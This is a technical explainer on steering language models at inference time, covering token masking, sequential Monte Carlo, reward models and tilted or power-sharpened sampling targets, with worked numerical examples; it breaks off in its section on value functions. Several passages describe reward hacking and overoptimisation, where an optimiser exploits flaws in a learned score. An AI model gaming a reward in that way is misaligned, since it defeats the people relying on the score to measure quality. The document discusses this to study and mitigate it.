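# Steering language models with reward models at inference time: from hard constraints to soft ones

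## From exact rules to learned scores

Inference-time steering methods control what a language model writes without retraining it. They leave the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, unchanged and instead change the procedure that turns those predictions into text. Steering is most dependable when the aim is an exact rule, such as valid program code or a sentence of 18 words, because a short program can check the output. A growing body of work replaces the rule with a reward model, a second model trained on human judgements to give answers a numerical score for a quality such as helpfulness or tone. Many of the same techniques still apply, but with fewer guarantees.

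A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of entries or more. For a given prompt and a given prefix, meaning the part of the answer written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that ends the answer. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

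$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the prefix before it. We call the model in this loop the base model. A steering method can change the probabilities before sampling each token, generate many complete answers and discard most of them, or extend several prefixes in parallel and drop the weak ones.

### Masking forbidden tokens

A hard constraint is a condition that an answer either meets or fails and that a program, called the verifier, can check exactly. The usual way to enforce one is locally constrained decoding, or masking. Before each draw, a checker finds the tokens that would immediately break the constraint. The sampler sets their probabilities to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one, and draws from those. If the output has to be JSON, a standard format for structured data, the first token must be an opening brace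 or bracket, so the mask removes everything else. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that companies including OpenAI use masking in production. In their timing test, it made generation only about 8% slower.

The weakness of masking is that it acts only on the next token. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the prompt "The Fed says" and a rule that no word may have more than five letters. With masking, the base model wrote "it will take at least 12 more meet". The mask allows "meet" because it has four letters, but the natural continuation is "meetings", which the rule forbids, and by then the sampler has no good way to continue. Another run produced "infl- ation", where a stray hyphen and space split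 the word into parts short enough to pass.

Dead ends like these are a visible case of a more general problem: masking distorts the relative probabilities of the answers that obey the rule. Suppose the base model starts with token A 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time, and that 1% of its continuations after A obey the rule, against 90% after B. Among the base model's rule-abiding answers, those that start with B are then ten times as common as those that start with A (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 against 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009). Masking still starts with A 90% of the time, because neither token breaks the rule yet. It then rescales the little probability left on allowed continuations after A as though they were ordinary text. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes the same effect, in which rescaling inflates the probability of tokens that lead into text that is unlikely under the base model.

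Masking can also produce output that breaks the rule. A sampler usually has a token limit, and a JSON answer can reach it with braces still open, even if every token was legal. When Dang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, 128 tokens to write a function call in JSON, masking yielded valid output about 95% of the time, even when combined with the particle method described below. They fixed this by tracking the remaining budget and keeping a token only if some valid ending still fits, which raised validity to 100% with almost no extra running time. The stricter mask does not correct the distortion, however, because it keeps a token even if the only valid endings that fit are improbable.

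### Conditioning on the rule

Ideally, we would instead sample from the base model's own distribution, restricted to answers that satisfy the rule. In the toy example, these samples would open with B about 91% of the time. Rejection sampling achieves this exactly by generating complete answers until one passes. But if one answer in a thousand passes, each accepted answer takes a thousand attempts on average, and for intricate rules the pass rate is far lower.

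Lew and colleagues proposed approximating the same distribution with sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), which statisticians had long used for tracking problems. SMC extends many prefixes, called particles, in parallel. After each extension, it updates every particle's weight according to how well the prefix fits the rule, correcting for any distortion from masking. It then replaces lightly weighted particles with copies of heavily weighted ones and repeats the process until all are complete. With enough particles, the result approaches the true conditional distribution.

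On the Federal Reserve prompt, this gave fluent text made up of short words, including the sentence "Is this the top of a wave or just the start?" Conditioning raises the probability of early tokens that leave easy ways to continue, which the mask does not do.

Lew and colleagues also explain why they sample from the conditional distribution rather than search for its most probable member. A thorough search for the most probable answer to "The Fed says" returned the word "no". That answer is improbable, but any particular long answer is even less probable, because the base model spreads its probability over an enormous number of long answers. This matters more once a score replaces the rule, because it is then more tempting to take the single highest-scoring answer.

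### One format for many checks

A grammar can test a prefix in microseconds. Other useful checks are slower, or only make sense at certain points in the text. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, put them all in one format, the potential: a function $\phi$ that takes a text and returns a non-negative number. A type checker returns 0 or 1. A simulator can return a score for the state that a plan leads to, and another language model can return a critique of the code so far. The target is the base model's distribution multiplied by all the potentials and rescaled:

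$$g(y) \propto p(y \mid x)\,\prod_i \phi_i(y)$$

When every potential is 0 or 1, this is the conditional distribution that rejection sampling produces, and when the potentials are graded, later work calls it a tilted distribution.

Their sampler treats fast and slow potentials differently. Masking requires checking every token in the vocabulary at every step, so only fast checks, such as grammars, are practical. The sampler runs slow checks only on tokens it has drawn, often only at natural boundaries such as the end of a line of Python, and factors the results into the particle weights. Loula and colleagues tested this on four tasks with ten particles each.

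| Task | Base model | Potentials | Base model alone | Steered with SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a planner's goal | Llama 3.1 8B | grammar; simulation of the plan | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Designing drug-like molecules | Llama 3.1 8B | grammar; validator for partial molecules | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Data-science code in Python | Llama 3 70B | runtime errors on a test case | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Database queries in SQL | Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct | grammar; check that columns belong to their tables | 0.53 | 0.62 |

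The scores are accuracies, except for the molecules, which are scored on a standard index of drug-likeness. In three of the four tasks, the steered model beat an unsteered model more than eight times its size. Part of that gain comes from having the checks, since a simulator or a test case provides information that the larger model did not have.

A better test of SMC itself compares it with a method that applies the same checks only to finished answers. SMC did as well or better with a tenth of the particles on three tasks. On the fourth, goal inference, it did better with a fifth as many in one comparison and half as many in another. Loula and colleagues summarise this as 5 to 10 times fewer particles, which slightly overstates the last result. Correcting for masking's distortion helped only modestly. They suggest the distortion may be milder in code-like output than in ordinary prose, so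 the small effect is weak evidence about chat answers.

In their slides on the work, Loula and colleagues describe potentials as a generalisation of "verifiers, scorers, reward models". The mathematics supports that, but the experiments did not test it, because every potential in the table is a program with a definite answer rather than a learned judgement of quality.

### Letting a model write the steering program

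*Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the potentials. In its system, DisCIPL, a large planner model (here OpenAI's GPT-4o) reads the user's request and writes a short Python program. The program contains a step function, which extends a prefix and scores the extension, and a check function, which tests the finished text. Small follower models (here Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters) then generate the text under the program's control. If the program crashes, the planner receives the error message and tries again.

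A typical request is for a sentence of exactly 18 words in which the fourth word is "Glasgow", the eighth "in" and the eleventh "and". Grand and colleagues tested requests like this for sentences and paragraphs, plus a small set of puzzles such as budgeted shopping lists and travel itineraries. In the table, the first number is the share of outputs that satisfied the constraints, and the number in brackets is a language model's grade for coherence, out of ten.

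| System | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B alone | 0.04 (9.0) | 0.60 (7.8) | 0.08 (8.7) |
| Llama 3.2 1B with DisCIPL, using SMC | 0.81 (5.7) | 0.88 (7.5) | 0.42 (6.4) |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.24 (9.1) | 0.87 (9.3) | 0.25 (9.4) |
| o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of 2024 | 0.95 (7.7) | 0.99 (8.8) | 0.82 (9.0) |

On sentences, a tiny model that almost never satisfied the rule on its own did so four times in five with a program that a much larger model wrote for it. The larger model satisfied the rule far less often. When the followers wrote whole sentences freely and the program only rejected failures at the end, the pass rate was 0.11.

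MIT EECS's own account, *Enabling small language models to solve complex reasoning tasks*, reports that DisCIPL's reasoning was 40.1% shorter than o1's and its cost 80.2% lower. It also describes DisCIPL's accuracy and coherence as similar to o1's, but the paper's figures only partly support this. DisCIPL's sentences scored two points lower than o1's on coherence, and on the puzzles it satisfied the constraints about half as often.

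In the coherence column, steering lowered the small model's score from 9.0 to 5.7. The verifier checks only the word count and whether "Glasgow" is the fourth word, so an awkward sentence passes as easily as a graceful one. DisCIPL's programs do try to protect fluency, by giving more weight to particles whose text is more probable under a general prompt for well-formed writing. This backfired on a task that required certain words, where the pass rate fell once there were more than eight particles. The planner had written a program that resampled after every word, and the required words were so improbable under the fluency prompt that resampling discarded the prefixes containing them. So even a system built for hard constraints already used a graded preference, and here it conflicted with the rule.

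Grand and colleagues name steering with reward models as an extension, and the MIT account reports a plan to test the system on users' "fuzzy preferences", which can't be expressed as explicitly in code. Neither would require a new program format, since a DisCIPL program can already multiply a particle's weight by any number, including a score from a language model acting as judge. *Sampling for Quality* (2026), by other researchers, builds reward potentials directly into the distribution that SMC targets.

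Hard rules remain useful in the meantime. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) describes steering small tutoring models to use a particular construction in conversation, such as "enjoy" followed by an -ing verb. Steering raised the success rate of a model with half a billion parameters from 58% to 98%, beating the previous best result, which came from a model 140 times larger. The researchers also had frontier models write the potentials, as in DisCIPL, and extended the method to hundreds of constructions.

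A rule can only partly check one target from their teaching syllabus, which asks the learner to use "but" for "an unexpected contrast". A program can find the word, but McCurdy and colleagues concede that evaluators may differ on whether the contrast is unexpected. *Step-by-Step Mastery* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines soft constraints as those that concern meaning and that no rule can verify.

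### What a reward model's score means

The standard substitute for the missing rule is a model trained on comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual recipe. People look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The trainer takes an existing language model and adds a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number, $r(x, y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons, connects those numbers to the choices:

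$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers the first answer. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ averaged over the comparisons. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, about 88%.

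Only the gap between scores has meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score does not change the predictions. Because each comparison is between answers to the same prompt, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the training loss. A score of 3 on its own therefore does not mean "good", and a 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a 2 on another.

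The size of the gap between two scores is also less reliable than the formula suggests. It represents how consistently people would choose one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. Nearly everyone may prefer the version without a typo, even though it is only slightly better. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, so any rescaling that preserves the order would work as well. This is true for picking the best of several finished answers, but not for a sampler that multiplies probabilities by a function of the score, because stretching the scale changes how strong the steering is.

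A reward model also compresses many dimensions of quality into a single score, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), and it learns that score from labels that record which answer won but not why. If the accurate answers in the training data tended to be longer, the comparisons alone do not show whether judges preferred them for their accuracy or their length.

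### Giving up the verifier

The first thing lost in moving from exact rules to learned scores is the guarantee that every answer is valid. With an exact rule, a sampler can use rough learned estimates to decide where to look and still guarantee that its answers obey the rule. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) proves this for one case. Its sampler uses a small statistical model to estimate how likely each prefix is to lead to an answer that obeys the rule. Bad estimates can lower the quality of the answers or slow the sampler down, but every answer it returns still obeys the rule, because at the final token the estimates reduce to an exact 0 or 1.

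A reward model provides only an estimate, with no such backstop. A potential of the form $e^{r}$ is never zero, so it makes bad answers rarer but doesn't exclude any. Dang and colleagues criticize earlier systems that steer with trained classifiers for the same reason.

A learned score can also be exploited. *What Broke & Why* (2026) observes that flattery has no effect on a program that runs tests, while a learned reward is an approximation with flaws that an optimiser can find. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) says that a verifier's acceptances should track the truth, that it should take much less compute than generating an answer, and that it should stay accurate when something is optimising against it. Reward models fail the third requirement under enough optimisation pressure, a failure known as overoptimisation.

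Even when it isn't exploited, an imprecise score limits how much selection improves the output. In a simulation from *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, using a score that correlated at 0.5 with true quality to pick the best of 4,096 candidates gave only about half the improvement that a perfect verifier would have. *What Broke & Why* recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible, and accepts learned rewards for tasks like open-ended helpfulness, where checking is mostly not possible.

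Exact rules and learned scores are harder to separate in practice than by definition. McCurdy and colleagues check for "enjoy" plus an -ing verb with a standard parsing library, but the parser is itself a trained model that sometimes parses sentences incorrectly. Still, whether a sentence contains this construction is a narrow question with a right answer, so the parser's mistakes are comparatively easy to find.

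With a verifier, rejection sampling can also stop at the first draft that passes, because nothing is gained by continuing. A reward score has no passing mark, so the next draft might always score higher, and whether a higher-scoring answer is really better depends on how reliable the reward model is at high scores. An engineer can set a threshold, but the score's zero point can shift from prompt to prompt, so the same threshold may be lenient on one question and unreachable on another.

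Learned scores can also fail on unusual text, whereas a word counter works equally well on a sonnet and on gibberish. A reward model is trained on a particular collection of answers, and *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) warns that a Bradley-Terry model can do well on its training data and still fail in situations that data didn't cover. Steering makes such situations more likely because it is meant to move the output away from what the base model would ordinarily write. Stronger steering depends more on scores for text unlike anything the human judges compared.

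The last difficulty is judging prefixes, which is most awkward for SMC because it has to decide early which particles to keep. For many exact rules, a program can determine whether a prefix can still be completed legally. Loula and colleagues require that a potential that reaches zero stay at zero for every continuation, so discarding a prefix with zero potential never loses a valid answer. The quality of a prefix doesn't determine the quality of the full answer in this way, because a clumsy opening can still lead to an excellent answer and a polished one to a false claim.

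Some exact checks also can't be run on unfinished text. For example, a program often has to be complete before its tests can run. McCurdy and colleagues deal with this by writing a quick check that looks for promising signs in the prefix, such as the word "enjoy", and a strict check for the finished text, but nobody can write an equivalent pair by hand for helpfulness.

An ordinary reward model, as Lambert explains, gives a single score to a whole answer. It accepts any text, so it can also score half an answer, but it isn't trained to make that score reflect how the answer will turn out. To predict the outcome, a sampler needs a value function, which estimates the expected final score if the base model continues from the prefix.

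## Turning a reward score into a sampling target

Forecasting how a prefix will turn out only helps once someone has decided what to do with the score of a finished answer. If one answer scores 4 and another scores 2, how much more often should the sampler produce the first? The reward model doesn't settle this. Its scores can be any real numbers, including negative ones, while a potential has to be a non-negative number that multiplies a probability. The usual conversion is the exponential, $\phi(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which gives the tilted distribution

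$$p_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\beta(x)}, \qquad Z_\beta(x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalising sum $Z_\beta(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The engineer chooses a positive number $\beta$, and $1/\beta$ is the steering strength. When $\beta$ is very large, every potential is close to 1, so the output is close to the base model's. As $\beta$ approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-scoring answer.

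Suppose the base model could give only four answers to some prompt.

| Answer | Reward | Base probability | Steered, β = 2 | Steered, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| C | 2 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| D | 4 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

At β = 1, D's potential is $e^4$, or about 54.6, and multiplying by its base probability gives 2.73. The same product is 0.50 for A, 0.82 for B and 1.11 for C, so the normalising sum is 5.15 and D's probability is 2.73/5.15, or 0.53. The sampler still gives answer A one time in ten, because the base model favoured it heavily. If D's score is a mistake, steering has made a rare bad answer the most common one. At β = 2, D's potential is only about 7.4, and the four answers are almost equally likely.

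### The trade-off behind the exponential

Plenty of other increasing functions would also favour high scores. The case for the exponential is that it solves a problem people already cared about. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from the objective that developers commonly use when they train a language model on human preferences. It looks for a distribution $q$ over answers that maximises

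$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is the average reward. The KL divergence is zero when $q$ equals the base model's distribution and grows as $q$ favours answers that the base model rarely gives, so $\beta$ sets how strongly $q$ is penalised for moving away from the base model.

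The solution takes two lines. Taking logarithms in the definition of the tilted distribution and rearranging gives $r = \beta \log (p_\beta / p) + \beta \log Z_\beta$. Substituting this for $r$ in the objective, and cancelling, leaves

$$J(q) = \beta \log Z_\beta(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\beta)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $q$ is the tilted distribution, which is therefore the unique best choice. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same answer with a Lagrange multiplier, but the identity above also gives the shortfall for any other $q$. As Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, a sampler that misses the target falls short of the best achievable objective by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from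 the target.

In the four-answer example at β = 1, the base model has an average reward of 0.80 and no KL penalty, so its objective is 0.80. Always answering D gives a reward of 4 and a KL penalty of log(1/0.05), or about 3.0, for an objective of 1.00. The tilted distribution has an average reward of 2.71 and a penalty of 1.07, for an objective of 1.64, the highest of the three.

So training and inference-time steering can share a target. Training adjusts one set of weights to approximate it on all prompts. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, argue that this sacrifices accuracy on individual prompts, and that sampling can instead use computation on the prompt at hand. Sampling is also possible when users can't change the weights, which is why Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, use the same target to steer agents built on proprietary models.

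Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that, in general, choosing the target and sampling from it are separate problems. Either can go wrong on its own, so even a perfect sampler will reproduce a badly chosen target.

### The score as evidence

The same formula is also an instance of Bayes' rule. Let $G$ be the event that an answer is good, and suppose that the probability of $G$ given a particular answer is $e^{r/\beta}$. Then

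$$P(y \mid x, G) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, P(G \mid x, y)}{P(G \mid x)} = p_\beta(y \mid x)$$

The base model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior, or what the base model would write given that the answer is good. Korbak and colleagues assume rewards of zero or below because a probability can't exceed 1. If scores have a maximum, subtracting it from every score meets this assumption without changing the tilted distribution, because the numerator and denominator change by the same factor. In the example, the rewards become −4, −3, −2 and 0, and at $\beta = 1$ the probabilities of being good are 0.02, 0.05, 0.14 and 1. D gets a 1 only because it has the highest score in the list, so these probabilities don't estimate how often people would approve of each answer. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian reading also gives little help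 with choosing $\beta$.

A hard constraint fits without adjustment. The probability of being good is 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest, so the normalising sum is the base model's pass rate and the posterior is the conditional distribution that rejection sampling produces. Korbak and colleagues note that, for a chatbot that must never swear, every answer without a curse has its base probability multiplied by the same factor. Passing answers have a reward of 0 and failing ones a reward of minus infinity, so $\beta$ has no effect.

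An easy mistake is to score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0 and then exponentiate. If one answer in a thousand passes before tilting, the tilted distribution at β = 1 raises the pass rate only to about 0.27%. Even at β = 0.1, more than 4% of answers fail.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) uses the general form, base model times potential, for many purposes. The potential can come from a model of human preferences or from a learned verifier's prediction that a solution is correct. It can also flag bad behaviour, so that testers can deliberately sample it for study.

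### Offsets and scales

Human comparisons determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an arbitrary constant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that this constant does not change the optimum. Adding 10 to all four rewards in the example multiplies every potential by the same factor, which cancels when the distribution is normalized. The constant therefore has no effect on the tilted distribution as long as the scores are unaltered, but it can have one if a non-linear transformation is applied before exponentiating.

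The scale of the rewards matters only relative to $\beta$. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, because the formula contains only their ratio. A setting of $\beta = 1$ therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the reward model, and an engineer who changes reward models has to tune $\beta$ again.

The same $\beta$ can also steer some prompts much harder than others. When steering is weak, the KL divergence from the base model is approximately

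$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\beta \,\|\, p) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim p}[r(x,y)]}{2\beta^2}$$

so a prompt on which the scores have twice the spread gets about four times the shift. Best-of-n, which draws several complete answers and keeps the top scorer, doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Faria and Smith show that, under strong assumptions about how rewards are distributed, best-of-n behaves roughly like a tilted distribution whose $\beta$ is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores on that prompt.

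One can imitate that by standardising the scores, which means drawing some answers, subtracting their mean score from each score and dividing by their standard deviation. But when all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, standardising inflates trivial differences, and possibly noise, until they are as large as the differences on any other prompt.

Raw scores also exaggerate small differences between very good answers. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers two answers, one that people would prefer to a reference answer 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, hardly anyone would notice the difference between the two. Yet at β = 1, using raw scores raises the second answer's odds against the first by a factor of 10. A learned reward model probably can't reliably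 tell such answers apart.

Wang and colleagues replace the score with $\log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. At β = 1, the potential is the predicted probability of beating the reference. It cannot exceed 1, and the factor of 10 shrinks to 1.01. Subtracting the reference score also removes the arbitrary constant, which would otherwise distort the result. For helpfulness, they set $r_{\text{ref}}$ to the 85th percentile of scores for the unsteered model's answers, estimated from 64 samples per prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as reference answers. The transformed scores gave better results for the same KL divergence, and less reward hacking. These results came from training a model's weights, so they are indirect evidence for inference-time sampling, although the target has the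 same form.

The choice of transformation can matter as much as the value of $\beta$. The table shows the results of several transformations on the four-answer example, all at $\beta = 1$.

| Treatment of the scores | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Standardised | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Clipped at 3 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Log-sigmoid, with C as the reference | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
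| Ranks | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Threshold: 2 or more passes | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Standardising changes little here only because the scores happen to have a standard deviation close to 1. Clipping limits the effect of a single extreme score, but where to clip depends on the zero point, so a ceiling that works on one prompt may be useless on another. Ranking replaces each score with the share of the base model's answers that score no higher, which makes prompts comparable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of mapping in its theory, so that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ranking discards how far the best answer scored above the others. It also limits the boost one answer can get over another to a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is why steering looks so weak in the table. A smaller $\beta$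 would strengthen it.

A threshold discards the most information from the score. If C and D both pass, they keep their base proportions of three to one, even though D scored twice as high. Answers below the threshold are all excluded, whether they score 1.9 or 0. The advantage is that the sampler can stop as soon as an answer passes, though this rule is only as good as the score.

Some applications need a real probability, such as the probability that a reply is safe to send. For these, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends adding a calibration layer that converts scores into probabilities that match observed frequencies. A calibrated probability can serve directly as the potential, raised to the power $1/\beta$ to adjust the strength. Exponentiating it as if it were a reward would give a much weaker target, since at β = 1 a reply certain to succeed would get only 2.7 times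 the weight of one certain to fail.

### Why sample at all?

This system gives an answer other than D almost half the time, even though D has the highest score. Korbak and colleagues argue that maximising reward alone treats a language model as a device for choosing one action. The optimum puts all its probability on the top answer, or on several if they tie, and loses the variety of the base model. They stress that this would happen even with a flawless reward. Variety matters, for example, when someone asks for a story twice and wants a different one the second time.

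*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) reports the same collapse in experiments that trained models to satisfy conditions such as containing a given word or sounding positive. One baseline maximised the target's own unnormalised probability as a reward. It scored well by concentrating on a few sequences, and its samples overlapped with one another more than those of any other baseline.

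The argument is stronger when the score is fallible. Faria and Smith explain that with a fixed $\beta$, extra computation brings the sampler closer to a fixed target. Best-of-n has no such target, so each increase in n pushes it further towards high scores, whether or not those scores are accurate. How well a fixed target protects against errors in the score depends on $\beta$, because if $\beta$ is too small, the target itself favours outputs that exploit those errors.

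Sampling can even find higher rewards than direct maximisation. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which algorithms designed to maximise reward achieve less of it than algorithms designed to sample, although both use the exact value function as a guide. This can happen because a value function averages over continuations, so a maximiser that always keeps the prefix with the highest average can discard the prefix that leads to the best answer.

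The argument is weaker for tasks where the user wants a single output, such as a translation. Korbak and colleagues grant this but note that a full distribution still carries information about the model's uncertainty. Many systems draw several samples and then choose one. Hwang and colleagues suggest keeping the trajectory with the highest reward when only one is needed. Faria and Smith instead pick the answer that agrees best with the other samples, which for a maths problem amounts to a majority vote.

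### The sum over every possible answer

Writing down the tilted distribution is easy, and so is comparing two answers under it. Their relative probability is

$$\frac{p_\beta(y \mid x)}{p_\beta(y' \mid x)} = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y' \mid x)}\, e^{(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))/\beta}$$

and the normalising sum cancels. Drawing an answer directly is another matter, because the sum covers every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{940}$ sequences of 200 tokens, and the reward model would have to score them all.

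Working token by token doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose that answer A begins with one token and that B, C and D all begin with another. The base model picks each opening half the time. At β = 1 the steered sampler should pick the second opening 90% of the time, but that figure can't be computed from the opening alone. It is the sum of the steered probabilities of B, C and D, which depend on their final scores. Khalaf and colleagues point out that for a real model, sampling even one exact next token requires a sum over every continuation of the prefix, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length.

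Rejection sampling avoids the sum. If the highest possible reward is known, the sampler can draw a complete answer from the base model and accept it with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$. Accepted answers follow the tilted distribution exactly. In the example at β = 1, the sampler accepts about one draft in eleven, which is manageable. But the number of drafts needed grows with the largest factor by which the target raises any answer's probability, and Rohatgi and colleagues note that this factor can be exponential in the length of the answer. They also show that the general problem can be computationally intractable without additional information about prefixes, so practical methods approximate the target.

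### Sharpening the base model too

The tilted distribution takes the base model's preferences as they are. A variant also exaggerates them, by raising the base probability of the whole answer to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1. *Sampling for Quality*, whose reward potentials score each prefix as well as the finished answer, uses this power-tempered target:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)^{\alpha} \prod_t \psi_t(x, y_{\le t})$$

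Here $\psi_t$ is the potential at step $t$, and the experiments set $\alpha$ to 4. The motivation comes from reasoning tasks. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sampled from the power distribution $p^\alpha$ without any reward. On mathematics, coding and science questions, this nearly matched or beat models trained with reinforcement learning.

It is tempting to assume that lowering the temperature does the same thing. Temperature is the standard setting that makes a sampler more or less adventurous, and a temperature of $1/\alpha$ raises each next-token probability to the power $\alpha$. The difference lies in when the rescaling happens. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the low-temperature distribution as

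$$p_{\text{temp}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\prod_t Z_t(y_{<t})}, \qquad Z_t(y_{<t}) = \sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t})^\alpha$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The power distribution divides by a single constant for all answers, while low temperature divides by a product that depends on the route taken. This is the same kind of local rescaling that makes masking distort a hard constraint.

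With the two openings from before and α = 2, the results are:

| Distribution | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Power distribution with rewards, β = 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Low temperature leaves the openings equally likely, because they already were, and sharpens only the choice among B, C and D. The power distribution makes A's opening more likely, because all of that opening's probability leads to one likely answer, while the other's is split among three. Karan and Du describe this as a preference for tokens with few but likely futures, and they argue that it helps a model avoid steps that look plausible but lead to poor answers.

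The last row combines the two. Sharpening makes rare answers rarer, so D's share drops from 0.53 to 0.17 with the same rewards and the same $\beta$. At $\alpha = 4$ it would be 0.004. A larger $\alpha$ therefore needs a stronger reward. Sharpening also tends to favour short answers, because every additional token lowers the probability of the whole answer. In the extreme, it becomes a search for the most probable answer, which in Lew and colleagues' experiment was the word "no".

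A fixed exponent $\alpha$ has the same problem as a fixed $\beta$. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) show in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that for exponents just above 1, the shift from the base model on a given prompt is proportional to the variance of the log-probabilities on that prompt. The same $\alpha$ can therefore barely change the distribution on one problem and nearly collapse it on another. They also tested sharpening combined with majority voting, without a reward model. At $\alpha = 4$, accuracy fell in seven of nine model-benchmark pairs, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

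This happened even though sharpening could raise the total probability of correct solutions. Suppose three derivations, each with probability 0.15, lead to the right answer and one with probability 0.30 leads to a wrong answer. The right answer wins the vote by 0.45 to 0.30. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power makes the wrong derivation outweigh the other three combined by more than five to one. Yang and colleagues reversed these losses, and outperformed standard methods that draw several samples, by replacing each solution's raw probability with its rank among solutions to the same prompt. They also levelled off the bonus for the top ranks so that a few solutions can't dominate the vote.

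## Scoring text that is not yet finished

A sampler that steers during generation has to score prefixes, because it picks each token before the answer is finished. In the four-answer example, it first chooses between an opening that leads only to A and one that leads to B, C or D. At β = 1, it should choose the second opening 90% of the time.

### The value function

The right score for a prefix is the average potential of the answers it leads to when the base model finishes it:

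$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[\phi(x, y)\big]$$

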